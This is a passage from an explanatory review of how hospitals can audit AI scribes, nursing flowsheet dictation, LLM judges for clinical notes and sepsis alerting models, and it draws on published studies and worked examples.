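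In the message study, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their three-product audit. But those physicians had the patient's message in front of them. They needed medical judgement, but not memory, to notice that a reply ignored signs of a blood clot, so the study could not test the effect of recall. A clinician can reduce the problem by jotting down allergies, medication changes and the diagnosis before opening the draft, then checking the draft for each.

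Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could make both kinds of error harder to catch. Most of the experimental evidence comes from diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

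When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. These drops are probably larger than they would be in practice. The radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez notes.

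Another study in the review is more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer, and a physician may similarly take a complete-looking draft as a sign that nothing is missing. The study had only ten readers, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

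Training may not solve the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect or made no difference. The problem also doesn't seem specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount when they believed a human expert had given it.

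A physician reviewing a note already knows the patient and the plan, so a false sentence may mislead them less than a false diagnosis would. But physicians sign many notes a day, and most contain nothing dangerous. Biro and colleagues suggest that their participants may have become less vigilant because most drafts had no error. If the same happens with scribes, better software could help less than hospitals expect. Suppose an update reduces the share of drafts with a serious error from 5% to 3%, but clinicians who have come to trust the software now correct only a third of these errors instead of 60%. The share of signed notes with a serious error would still be 2%.

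There is some self-reported evidence on how often people check AI-written documents. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI-written texts line by line. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient if it had entered the record.

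Users who trusted the tools more reported checking a smaller share of the texts (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less find fewer reasons for distrust, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. The true share of texts checked may be lower than 70%, since few professionals like to admit signing documents they haven't read.

### What clinicians change before they sign

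A hospital that keeps both the AI draft and the signed note can calculate the edit rate, which is the share of the draft's words that the clinician changes before sign-off. The edit rate is a tempting measure of quality because a computer can calculate it at almost no cost and without reviewers.

In the UC Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor supplied data on how much physicians edited 960 notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

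The vendor counted every word that a physician added, replaced or deleted, then divided the total by the number of words in the final note. This formula can give odd results:

- A physician adds 50 words of examination findings to an accurate 450-word draft. The edit rate is 10% (50/500).
- A physician cuts an accurate but wordy 600-word draft to 300 words. The edit rate is 100% (300/300).
- A physician corrects one wrong dose in a 500-word draft. The edit rate is 0.2% (1/500).

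Only the last draft contained an error, and it has the lowest edit rate. Similarly, the ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot rated 26 drafts and reported no quality concerns, yet their median edit rate was 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice, where physicians did report problems. The specialists' figure comes from only 21 notes, and only three specialists took part, so it may reflect a few people's preferences about wording or layout.

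Physicians probably edited many drafts that they considered sound. They reported no quality concerns in 68% of the notes they rated, but among the notes with edit data, they left only about 15% unchanged. The two samples differ, but the gap is too wide for error correction to be the main reason for editing.

The University of California, Irvine has a much larger set of edits, from a pilot of Abridge's scribe that ran from December 2023 to April 2025. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections by 241 clinicians. They used a dictionary of about 71,000 entries to count everyday terms, such as "high blood pressure", and their professional equivalents, such as "hypertension".

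Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and professional terms by 29.1% between draft and final note. Clinicians were therefore mainly shortening the drafts, not translating them into medical language. They replaced an everyday term with its professional equivalent in only 5.8% of sections.

The researchers also grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. Most (175) made moderate changes, and 28 removed so many terms that they had probably restructured whole drafts. In the other four clinicians' notes, the counts of these terms never changed between draft and final version. Those four may have signed without reading, read every draft and found it acceptable, or corrected doses and dates, which the dictionary would not count.

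None of these counts measures accuracy. If one clinician deletes an invented symptom and another deletes a real one to save space, the software records both edits the same way. A hospital that rewarded low edit rates would also encourage clinicians to stop correcting notes.

Unedited notes are the hardest to interpret because they don't show whether the physician read the draft. Suppose two clinics each produce 1,000 drafts and leave 150 unedited, so both report the same share of unedited notes. Physicians at the first clinic read all 1,000 drafts and found nothing to change in those 150, while physicians at the second signed the 150 without reading them. If 5.3% of those unread drafts contain a potentially serious error, the rate that physicians reported at UC Davis, about eight such errors enter the record at the second clinic.

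A hospital can tell the two clinics apart by checking a random sample of unedited notes against their transcripts. The EHR's activity log may also help, since a physician who had a 600-word note open for eight seconds did not read it.

To measure how well sign-off works, reviewers need the transcript, draft and signed note from each visit. If they find 60 errors in 200 drafts and 24 of them remain in the signed notes, the clinicians corrected 60% of the errors. Reviewers should also look for errors that clinicians introduced while editing. UC Irvine's EHR preserved two of these three texts, the drafts and the final notes. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter in a medical informatics journal, that current evaluations focus on the first draft and that researchers should follow errors after sign-off.

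### How an error spreads after sign-off

Suppose the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia takes 25 mg of metoprolol twice a day, but the emergency physician signs a note that lists 50 mg. The ward physician copies the dose into the admission note. It then appears in the next morning's progress note and, a week later, in the discharge summary, and the patient's family doctor updates the medication list to match. If someone then corrects the emergency note, the other four documents still have the wrong dose. They also appear to confirm one another, although all four come from the same mistake.

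An omission spreads differently from other errors because clinicians can't copy a missing fact into later notes. In Sorin and Klang's example, a patient mentions shortness of breath, but if the note leaves it out, the next clinician may not know that the patient raised it. If a note leaves out the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why.

Signed notes also feed quality measures, disease registries and other AI tools. O'Kane and colleagues describe AI scribes that may use the existing chart when they draft a new note. A wrong dose in one signed note could therefore reappear in the next AI draft. An auditor who checked that draft against the chart would then find that the two agreed.

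Sorin and Klang acknowledge that errors spread through copying and pasting before AI scribes existed. Their letter, which was not peer reviewed, describes how errors could spread but does not measure how often they do. Even so, auditors who find a serious error in a signed note need to correct the original and also search later notes, letters and medication lists for copies.

### Other checks a hospital can add

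Some scribes link each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. A physician who doubts the words "no leg swelling" can click on them and see whether anyone mentioned swelling. This makes a false statement much quicker to check, but it does little for an omission, which leaves no sentence to click on. Links can also mislead. In the consultation where the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, a link from "thumb splint applied" could lead to the clinician's words about the splint, and the physician would have to read the next line to discover the mistake. Sánchez also warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust in an AI system without helping people distinguish right from wrong output, and links that nobody clicks might have the same effect.

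Repeated audits of random notes can find omissions, but small audits are slow to detect a change. A hospital that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of notes with a serious error needs about 435 notes from before the change and 435 from after it, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. At 20 notes a month, collecting the second group would take almost two years.

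Changes in the rate of more common errors can be detected with fewer notes. If the share of notes with any error doubled from 30% to 60%, about 40 notes from each period would be enough to detect the change. A hospital can therefore count all errors to detect a change quickly, then examine the serious ones individually. It can also review extra notes in which errors are more likely to remain, such as unedited notes or those from noisy rooms, as long as it reports these separately from the random sample.

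Changes in edit rates are more useful than the rates themselves. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, to detect early when physicians become less vigilant. A sudden increase in heavy editing could mean that an update made the drafts worse. A gradual increase in unedited notes could mean that the drafts have improved or that physicians have stopped reading them, so it should prompt an audit. Editing habits differ so much that comparing physicians with their own past is more informative than comparing them with each other.

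A vendor's update can abruptly change the errors that reviewers need to look for, even when it improves the average note. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that replacing a scribe's language model with a larger one made its notes considerably more accurate, partly because they were longer. Among the larger model's notes, longer ones also tended to contain more false or unsupported statements, although these remained a small share of all errors. Clinicians also had more text to review.

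Hospitals may not know when an update has happened. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they audited, so they could record only the dates on which they collected the notes. A hospital can require notice of updates in its contract. It can also keep a fixed set of recordings, perhaps 50 consultations with actors, and run them through the scribe every month. Notes from before and after an update would then come from the same conversations, so differences between patients could not explain a change in the error rate. Using actors also means the hospital does not have to keep recordings of real patients.

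Staff and patients can report errors that sampling misses. A ward nurse may notice that a note contradicts what the patient says about her medicines, and a pharmacist may question a dose. Patients, who were present for the conversation, can increasingly read their notes online. They may notice that a note omits a symptom the physician has forgotten, though few could tell that the plan names the wrong drug.

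The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. Ten reports in a month could reflect ten errors or several hundred, and reports may increase only because the hospital made reporting easier. Reports are more useful if the EHR marks which notes began as AI drafts, so that investigators can look for the same error in other notes from the same software. Some errors come to light much later, through legal claims. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI was identified as a possible factor in a patient's care. The article does not limit these claims to scribes.

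### Can another AI model check the notes?

An LLM judge is a large language model that checks another model's output. For a scribe, the judge reads the transcript and the draft note, then reports problems or scores the draft. Unlike human auditors, it could check every note, and some results are promising. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge rated AI-written summaries of patients' records. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' scores (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician.

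A judge with good agreement on overall quality can still miss an omitted allergy. To test this, Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew lacked a particular fact. They first examined 98 clinician-written reference notes in two public collections, but every one differed materially from its transcript. So they repaired these notes, added notes from consultations they had written themselves, and made flawed copies. In 293 copies they removed the main statement of one fact, and in 202 they added or altered something.

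The researchers then tested eight simple judges. Each checked either for unsupported statements alone or for missing information as well, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score, and was run either once or eight times. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the judge rated the flawed copy below the correct one. They counted a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The lowest score, no better than chance, came from a judge that looked only for unsupported statements. Even 0.63 overstates how useful these judges would be in practice, because a hospital has only one version of each note and no correct copy to compare it with.

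According to Fox and colleagues, the difference arises because the model can look up the words of a false statement in the transcript, whereas the question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look up. They tried changing the instructions, asking several times and having software search for a better prompt, but this mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes, whether or not anything was missing.

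In a different procedure that worked better, the model first lists the facts in the transcript, such as "penicillin caused a rash", then checks whether the note contains each one. This turns every possible omission into a specific question that the model can answer by searching the note. The researchers tested the procedure both as separate steps and as a single prompt.

| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
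|---|---|---|
| Best of the simple judges that give a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple yes/no judge, asked once about errors and missing information | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List of facts, checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List of facts, checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The simple yes/no judge flagged the most notes with omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the correct ones. The single prompt with a list of facts found nearly as many omissions with about a fifth of the false alarms. Suppose 180 of 1,000 drafts lack an important fact. At the rates in the table, that prompt would flag about 66 of them and 51 of the other 820. Its positive predictive value would be about 57%, high enough to make the flags worth reading, but the prompt would miss 114 of the 180.

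Both versions of this procedure had trouble when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the physical examination section left out a finding that the assessment mentioned.

These results come from another preprint by Composo, the evaluation company. Its finding about simple judges is more credible because the company's own judge was among those tested and scored 0.518 on omissions. The better results for the new procedure favor the company, so independent researchers should repeat them. The main tests also used only one family of models, with little computing time for each answer. The gap between omissions and other errors remained when the researchers ran two of the simple judges on a model from another family. But one of those two flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of correct notes, so a newer or different model may do better.

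A hospital can't simply adopt the thresholds from such a study. When Fox and colleagues applied the judges to 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, none of the thresholds carried over. The hospital would have to compare the judge with its own clinicians on its own notes. According to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a judge's agreement with experts may vary with its model and instructions, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison after changing either.

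It also has to decide when to run the judge. The judge can run after sign-off, to help auditors choose which notes to read, or before sign-off, to flag omissions to the physician, such as a reaction to penicillin that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out. The physician then only has to recognise the missing fact rather than recall it. But physicians may come to assume that a note without a flag is complete, much as the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. That assumption would often be wrong with a judge that misses more than 60% of omissions.

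## What changes when nurses document with an AI scribe?

Audits of AI scribes have mostly examined prose notes that a physician signs after a visit. Nurses on hospital wards write some prose too, but they mostly fill in flowsheets. These are large tables in the EHR with a row for each item, such as pulse, pain score or skin condition, and a column for each time a nurse records it. Nurses enter a number in some rows and choose from a fixed list in others. One hospital's flowsheet can have thousands of rows, according to *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers.

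*The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that hospital nurses enter about one flowsheet value a minute, or 720 in a 12-hour shift. When the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia reaches the ward, her nurse records her breathing rate, oxygen saturation, alertness, lung sounds, the skin over her heels and the state of her intravenous (IV) line, then repeats much of this every few hours. These entries matter as a series because a breathing rate of 24, for example, is more worrying if it was 16 at noon.

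### Why nurses have to speak their findings

A physician's conversation with a patient contains much of what goes into the note. A nurse can listen to a patient's lungs, feel for a pulse and look at a wound without speaking, so a microphone captures none of it. Nurses who use an AI scribe therefore have to say their findings aloud, for example, "Breath sounds are clear on both sides. The left heel is red."

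Nurses tend to keep their assessments in their heads rather than say them aloud, a nurse informaticist at Mercy told HealthLeaders, a trade publication. Mercy, a 44-hospital system based in St. Louis, is testing Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. It took about a year to prepare the tool for nurses, partly to learn how they talk at the bedside.

Narration also changes the visit, because patients hear what the nurse is checking and may ask about it, but so may anyone else in the room. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, raised related concerns that the software has to separate small talk from essential information and, on a children's ward, work out who is the patient and who is family. At Advocate Health, a system based in North Carolina, nurses decided when to activate the tool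 and how to narrate without disrupting care, according to AONL's *Advocate Health offers tips to make nurses want to use ambient AI*.

### How speech becomes a field value

Corbeil and colleagues describe a three-step method. A language model first splits the nurse's dictation into single-topic segments. Because the flowsheet is too long for most models to process at once, the software searches for the rows closest in meaning to each segment. Finally, the model chooses among those rows and converts the nurse's words into a value that the row accepts. If the search leaves out the correct row, the model can't choose it. A follow-up method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based Nurse Observation Extraction* (2026) adds a written description to each row, because a label such as "weight-bearing status" may not give the model enough information on its own.

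Several kinds of error can result:

- **Wrong field.** "She's at 92" could refer to her pulse or her oxygen saturation. A pulse of 92 is unremarkable, but a saturation of 92% may need attention.
- **Wrong side or site.** "The IV site is clean" is ambiguous if the patient has a line in each arm. Corbeil and colleagues found that models had trouble inferring an identifier that the nurse had left out.
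- **Wrong point on a scale.** Models also had trouble matching a description to a medical scale. A patient who opens her eyes only when the nurse calls her name scores 3 out of 4 for eye opening on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and a model might enter 4.
- **Wrong time.** A nurse may measure oxygen saturation before and after turning up the oxygen. If the draft keeps only the second value, the drop that prompted the change disappears.
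- **A normal finding without an examination.** At Mercy, a nurse might say "Pulses are palpable" after feeling the pulses in the feet. The software then fills in every pulse in the flowsheet, because the nurse didn't specify which ones.

The last error is especially hard to notice because most patients have normal pulses and the entry looks routine. But a missing pulse in one foot can mean a blocked artery, and a colleague who reads that all pulses were present may not check again. Software can instead leave the field blank and mark it as incomplete. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a scribe for nursing incident reports in Singapore that does this when the supervisor's account is missing a safety-critical element.

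Vendors and hospitals rely on the nurse to catch the remaining errors. Checking 720 values at two seconds each would take 24 minutes of the shift. Nurses have to choose the row and the number when they type a value, but they can accept a whole screen of drafted values without considering each one.

### The rollouts at Mount Sinai and Oracle

In late July 2026, Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, Florida, began giving inpatient nurses Chart with Art, Epic's AI scribe. Mount Sinai Medical Center (2026) described itself as the fourth health system in the country to do so. About eight or nine day-shift nurses on one medical-surgical unit started the pilot, according to TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*. The hospital chose to start with head-to-toe assessments because they are fairly predictable, and nurses speak their findings into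 a handheld device during them. The hospital plans to add pain assessments and skin documentation, and to expand to about 20 nurses on the unit before continuing the rollout.

Hospital policy requires the nurse to review and correct the draft before it enters the record. Patients can decline the recording. The nurses wrote scripts and practised before using the tool with patients.

Mount Sinai did not yet have documentation metrics for nurses when TechTarget reported on the pilot. The hospital's figure of nearly 30% less time in the chart per encounter is for physicians. The hospital also says its physicians confirmed the technology before nurses received it, but a good visit note is weak evidence that the software can put a spoken finding in the right flowsheet row. The hospital plans to compare patient experience scores across units, which may show whether patients like the narration but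 can't show whether the entries are correct.

Oracle Health, another large EHR vendor, announced its nursing tool on 14 September 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*). Nurses can use it to search the chart by voice, read AI-written summaries of a patient's history and current condition, and dictate values into structured fields. At launch, it is available only for inpatient settings (TechTarget, *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses*).

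Oracle promises automation "while keeping clinicians in control", but its nursing announcement does not describe a step where the nurse confirms each value. Oracle (2026) was more explicit about dictation a month earlier, stating that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing all documentation. A hospital considering the tool should find out whether a spoken value can reach the chart, and any model that reads the chart, before the nurse approves it. BayCare, a Florida health system that has given Oracle feedback on its nursing tools, describes a voice-charting pilot in which staff can check the transcription on screen before saving it to the chart.

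The announcement includes no results for nurses. Oracle says its software has saved physicians 400,000 hours, and BayCare's chief information officer spoke only of the tool's "potential" to reduce nurses' charting after shifts. The summaries also need to be tested separately. If a nurse confirms a wrong value in the morning, the software could repeat it in the summary that the evening nurse reads instead of the chart.

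Some measurements can be charted without speech. AtlantiCare, a health system that plans to give nurses Oracle's voice charting, is also installing bedside monitors that send vital signs straight to the EHR, according to *AtlantiCare cuts documentation time by 50% with Oracle AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. This removes the risk of a misheard number, though a loose sensor can still give a wrong reading.

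### What studies have measured

The best direct measurement of documentation time comes from German long-term care, not hospitals. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, 2026), observers followed 52 registered nurses in 14 facilities through a morning shift, then followed 44 of them again about eight weeks after the facilities introduced voize, a smartphone app that turns dictation into structured entries. Documentation time fell by an average of 15 minutes per shift (95% interval 8 to 22 minutes) from a baseline of about 54. The nurses reported saving 31 minutes, about twice what the observers recorded, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much time a tool saves.

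The study had no control group, and the maker of voize employed the observers. Nobody audited the entries for accuracy. Nurses' ratings of their documentation's completeness fell from 3.27 to 2.83 on a five-point scale, although the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Time spent reviewing entries rose from 0.8 to about 1.5 minutes per shift. Some checking may have been counted as documentation time, but the recorded review time is too short to give much assurance that nurses examined each entry carefully.

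Bon Secours Mercy Health, an American hospital system, reported saving 20.6 minutes per nurse in a 12-hour shift, according to HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing*. The hospital system required nurses to use the tool, so the result does not depend only on volunteers. The paper also gives a figure of 36.3 minutes, but this extrapolates the best results to the whole system. The lead author now works at Microsoft, which sells a nursing scribe. He and his co-authors attribute the gap between units to leadership rather than the product, but they would need evidence that the slower units weren't spending their time correcting drafts.

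Research on accuracy has mostly tested software, not what nurses save in the chart. Corbeil and colleagues used 149 dictations from three hospitals, in which expert nurses had marked 1,788 values. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall R (the share of marked values that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 88.5% without examples and 92.4% when given similar dictations from the same hospital. If precision and recall were equal, about one of the 12 values in an average dictation would be missing or wrong before the nurse's review. Newer models may do better. The score measures how well the output matched what the nurses said, not whether their findings were true.

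*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that a hospital in Taiwan built for nurses who mix Mandarin and English. The system sorts a spoken note into four fields: data, action, response and teaching. Training the speech recognition on nurses' recordings cut its error rate from 44.8% to 6.7%. On 327 samples, the system scored 0.82 out of 1 for sorting content into the right fields, compared with 0.85 when it started from human transcripts. But this score depends only on whether each field has content, so a wrong blood pressure in the right field would count as a success.

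An LLM judge found at least one hallucination in 26 of the 327 drafts (8%). It also found hallucinations in 28 drafts made from human transcripts, so the language model that structures the text, rather than transcription errors, is probably responsible for most of them. The judge was the same model that had written the drafts, it looked for unsupported statements but not omissions, and the researchers did no formal manual check. By August 2025, nurses were using the system for 65,417 notes a month. If the sample was typical, about 5,200 of those drafts contained a hallucination before review. The study does not report how many of these hallucinations nurses corrected.

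None of these studies measured both the time nurses saved and the accuracy of what they signed. A trial now under way at the University of Wisconsin, *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, will enrol about 250 nurses and nursing assistants, with hospital units randomly assigned to start using the software at week 8, 11 or 14. This design will give much better evidence on time than a before-and-after study, but the trial may not measure accuracy, since its stated goals are only to reduce time in flowsheets and improve staff wellbeing.

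### Comparing each value with the recording and the patient

A hospital can test flowsheet entries with the sampling and double reading that work for notes, but it needs to check individual values. It also needs two sources: the recording of what the nurse said, and the findings of a second nurse who examines the patient within a few minutes without seeing the draft. The following invented cases show why.

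| The nurse said | The second nurse found | The draft has | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left heel is red" | Left heel red | Right heel red | The software chose the wrong side |
| "The left heel is red" | Right heel red | Left heel red | One of the nurses made a mistake |
| Nothing about foot pulses | No pulse in the right foot | Both foot pulses present | The software filled in a normal finding |
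| Nothing about the heels | Left heel red | Blank | The first nurse didn't look, or didn't say so |

An auditor would find no error in the second and fourth cases from the recording alone, and could not tell from the second nurse's findings alone whether the software or the first nurse had mixed up the heels.

Two nurses won't always agree, particularly on lung sounds or scales that need judgement. Even two expert annotators labelling the same written dictations for Corbeil and colleagues agreed only 86.8% of the time. The hospital can measure this background disagreement by having pairs of nurses assess some patients without the scribe. It should also check typed entries the same way, because nurses who chart from memory two hours later make mistakes too.

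Overall accuracy can be misleading because most findings are normal. If 30 of 1,000 foot pulses are absent, software that always enters "present" will be right 97% of the time but miss all 30 absent pulses. The hospital should report results for abnormal findings separately, and may need simulated patients to collect enough abnormal findings. As with notes, comparing drafts with saved values will show how many errors the nurses corrected.

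### How charting changes the alerts

Alerting models can read flowsheet fields, so an error in one may affect the patient even if no colleague looks at the entry. Suppose the patient with pneumonia is breathing 28 times a minute, but the draft has 20 and her nurse accepts it. Her estimated risk of sepsis might then be 8% instead of 13%, which is below the hospital's 10% threshold, so nobody would receive an alert.

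A change in charting can also affect a model even when every recorded value is correct. Rossetti and colleagues explain that unusually frequent assessments, entries at odd hours and comments in optional fields can indicate that a nurse is worried. They cite research in which such patterns predicted deterioration up to 48 hours before physiological measurements changed.

An AI scribe could erase the warning signal in nurses' optional comments. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate. Nurses typing by hand add a comment for 20 of those 50 and for 80 of the other 950. Of the patients with a comment, 20% deteriorate, compared with 5% overall, so a model trained on these records learns to estimate a higher risk when there is a comment. The hospital then introduces a scribe that drafts a comment for half of all patients, whether or not the nurse is worried. Now 25 of the 500 patients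 with a comment deteriorate, or 5%, so a comment no longer helps predict deterioration. The model still estimates a higher risk for patients with a comment, and therefore overestimates the risk for hundreds of them.

How an AI scribe affects an alerting model depends on local charting habits. Some hospitals have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others require them to confirm that each finding is "within defined limits". Where nurses chart only abnormal findings, a model may have learned to treat any entry about lung sounds as a sign of trouble, and a scribe that records "clear" for every patient would mislead it. A scribe could also allow earlier alerts, because the model receives a breathing rate sooner if nurses speak it at the bedside instead of typing it an hour later.

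An update to the scribe can change charting again, even if nurses' behaviour stays the same. Abridge, a scribe vendor, says its latest nursing system drafted about 30% to 40% more flowsheet fields than the previous generation. A model that uses the number or timing of entries could then respond as if the patients had changed.

Rossetti and colleagues warn that exported data may not show whether a value came from a monitor, a nurse's typing or ambient listening. If a hospital marks the origin of each entry, it can investigate changes in how often alerts occur. It should also tell the team responsible for its alerting models before a ward starts using the scribe or receives an update. A staggered rollout like the one in Wisconsin would let that team compare alerts on wards with and without the scribe over the same weeks.

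## How is an alerting or triage model tested before use?

An alerting model that worked for its developer may do badly at the hospital that buys it, because charting habits, patients and laboratory routines differ between hospitals. The hospital can check this by testing the model on its own patients before any nurse receives an alert. It defines the event it wants to predict, identifies past patients who had it and compares the model's scores with those cases. It then runs the model silently on live data, chooses a threshold, checks the results for different groups of patients and decides whether to switch the alerts on.

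Much of the published evidence on these steps concerns the sepsis model that Epic supplies with its EHR. Epic released the model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

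### Deciding which patients had sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so the hospital needs a rule for finding cases in its records. Three definitions are common in the United States:

- **Sepsis-3**, the usual research definition, requires a suspected infection and failing organs. A computer typically looks for a culture of blood or another body fluid, antibiotics, and a worsening score for organ function.
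- **SEP-1**, from the federal Medicare programme's quality measure, looks for signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with organ dysfunction.
- **Adult Sepsis Event**, the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied all three sepsis definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, and tested Epic's revised model against each. One of their measures was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC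 of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |

The PPVs and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV was higher under Sepsis-3, mainly because that definition labels more than twice as many patients as septic. A vendor could therefore quote 0.94 and a critic 5.9% for the same software.

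Definitions of sepsis that depend on treatment can exclude septic patients who were never treated. Wong and colleagues note that their version of Sepsis-3 includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If staff miss a septic patient and she never gets antibiotics, an alert about her counts as false, even though the hospital bought the model to find patients like her.

The time of onset is also uncertain. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives three hours' warning by that definition may alert staff four hours after many clinicians would have begun treatment.

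### Why billing codes are a poor substitute

Hospitals can test a sepsis model against their existing billing codes at almost no cost. Hospital staff assign these codes for payment, usually after discharge. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says that people bill differently across services and hospitals, so codes alone probably don't identify sepsis accurately. For example, one hospital may code sepsis for a patient with pneumonia and briefly low blood pressure, while another codes only pneumonia for a similar patient. If a model flagged both patients, the test would count the first alert as correct and the second as a false alarm.

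Billing codes also lack a time of onset. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used discharge codes to label sepsis cases at two German hospitals. The researchers, some of whom were employees of the software company Dedalus, could tell whether an alert had occurred during a sepsis patient's stay, but not whether it came before the sepsis began. An alert that came after diagnosis would therefore count as a success even though it did nothing for the patient.

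Chart review can correct some of these mistakes, but clinicians cannot read hundreds of thousands of charts, so hospitals use a computable rule to label everyone and have clinicians check a sample. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their rules by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. If the reviewers drew those records from all encounters, only about one would have had sepsis, which is too few to show how often the rule misses cases.

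A more informative review would sample the two groups separately, with reviewers who can't see the model's scores. Suppose clinicians read 100 charts that the rule labelled as sepsis and confirm 80, then read 100 that it labelled as free of sepsis and find one case. If the rule labels 29 of 1,000 patients as septic, about 23 of those 29 have sepsis, but so do about 10 of the other 971. The rule has therefore missed about 30% of the cases, even though it was right about 99 of the 100 negative charts. Because that estimate depends on a single chart, the hospital would need to read several hundred negative charts or concentrate on suspicious ones, such as those of patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

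### What the Michigan test found

Epic developed the original model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. According to Singh, the model was therefore trained to predict only the cases clinicians had noticed, at the time they noticed them, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

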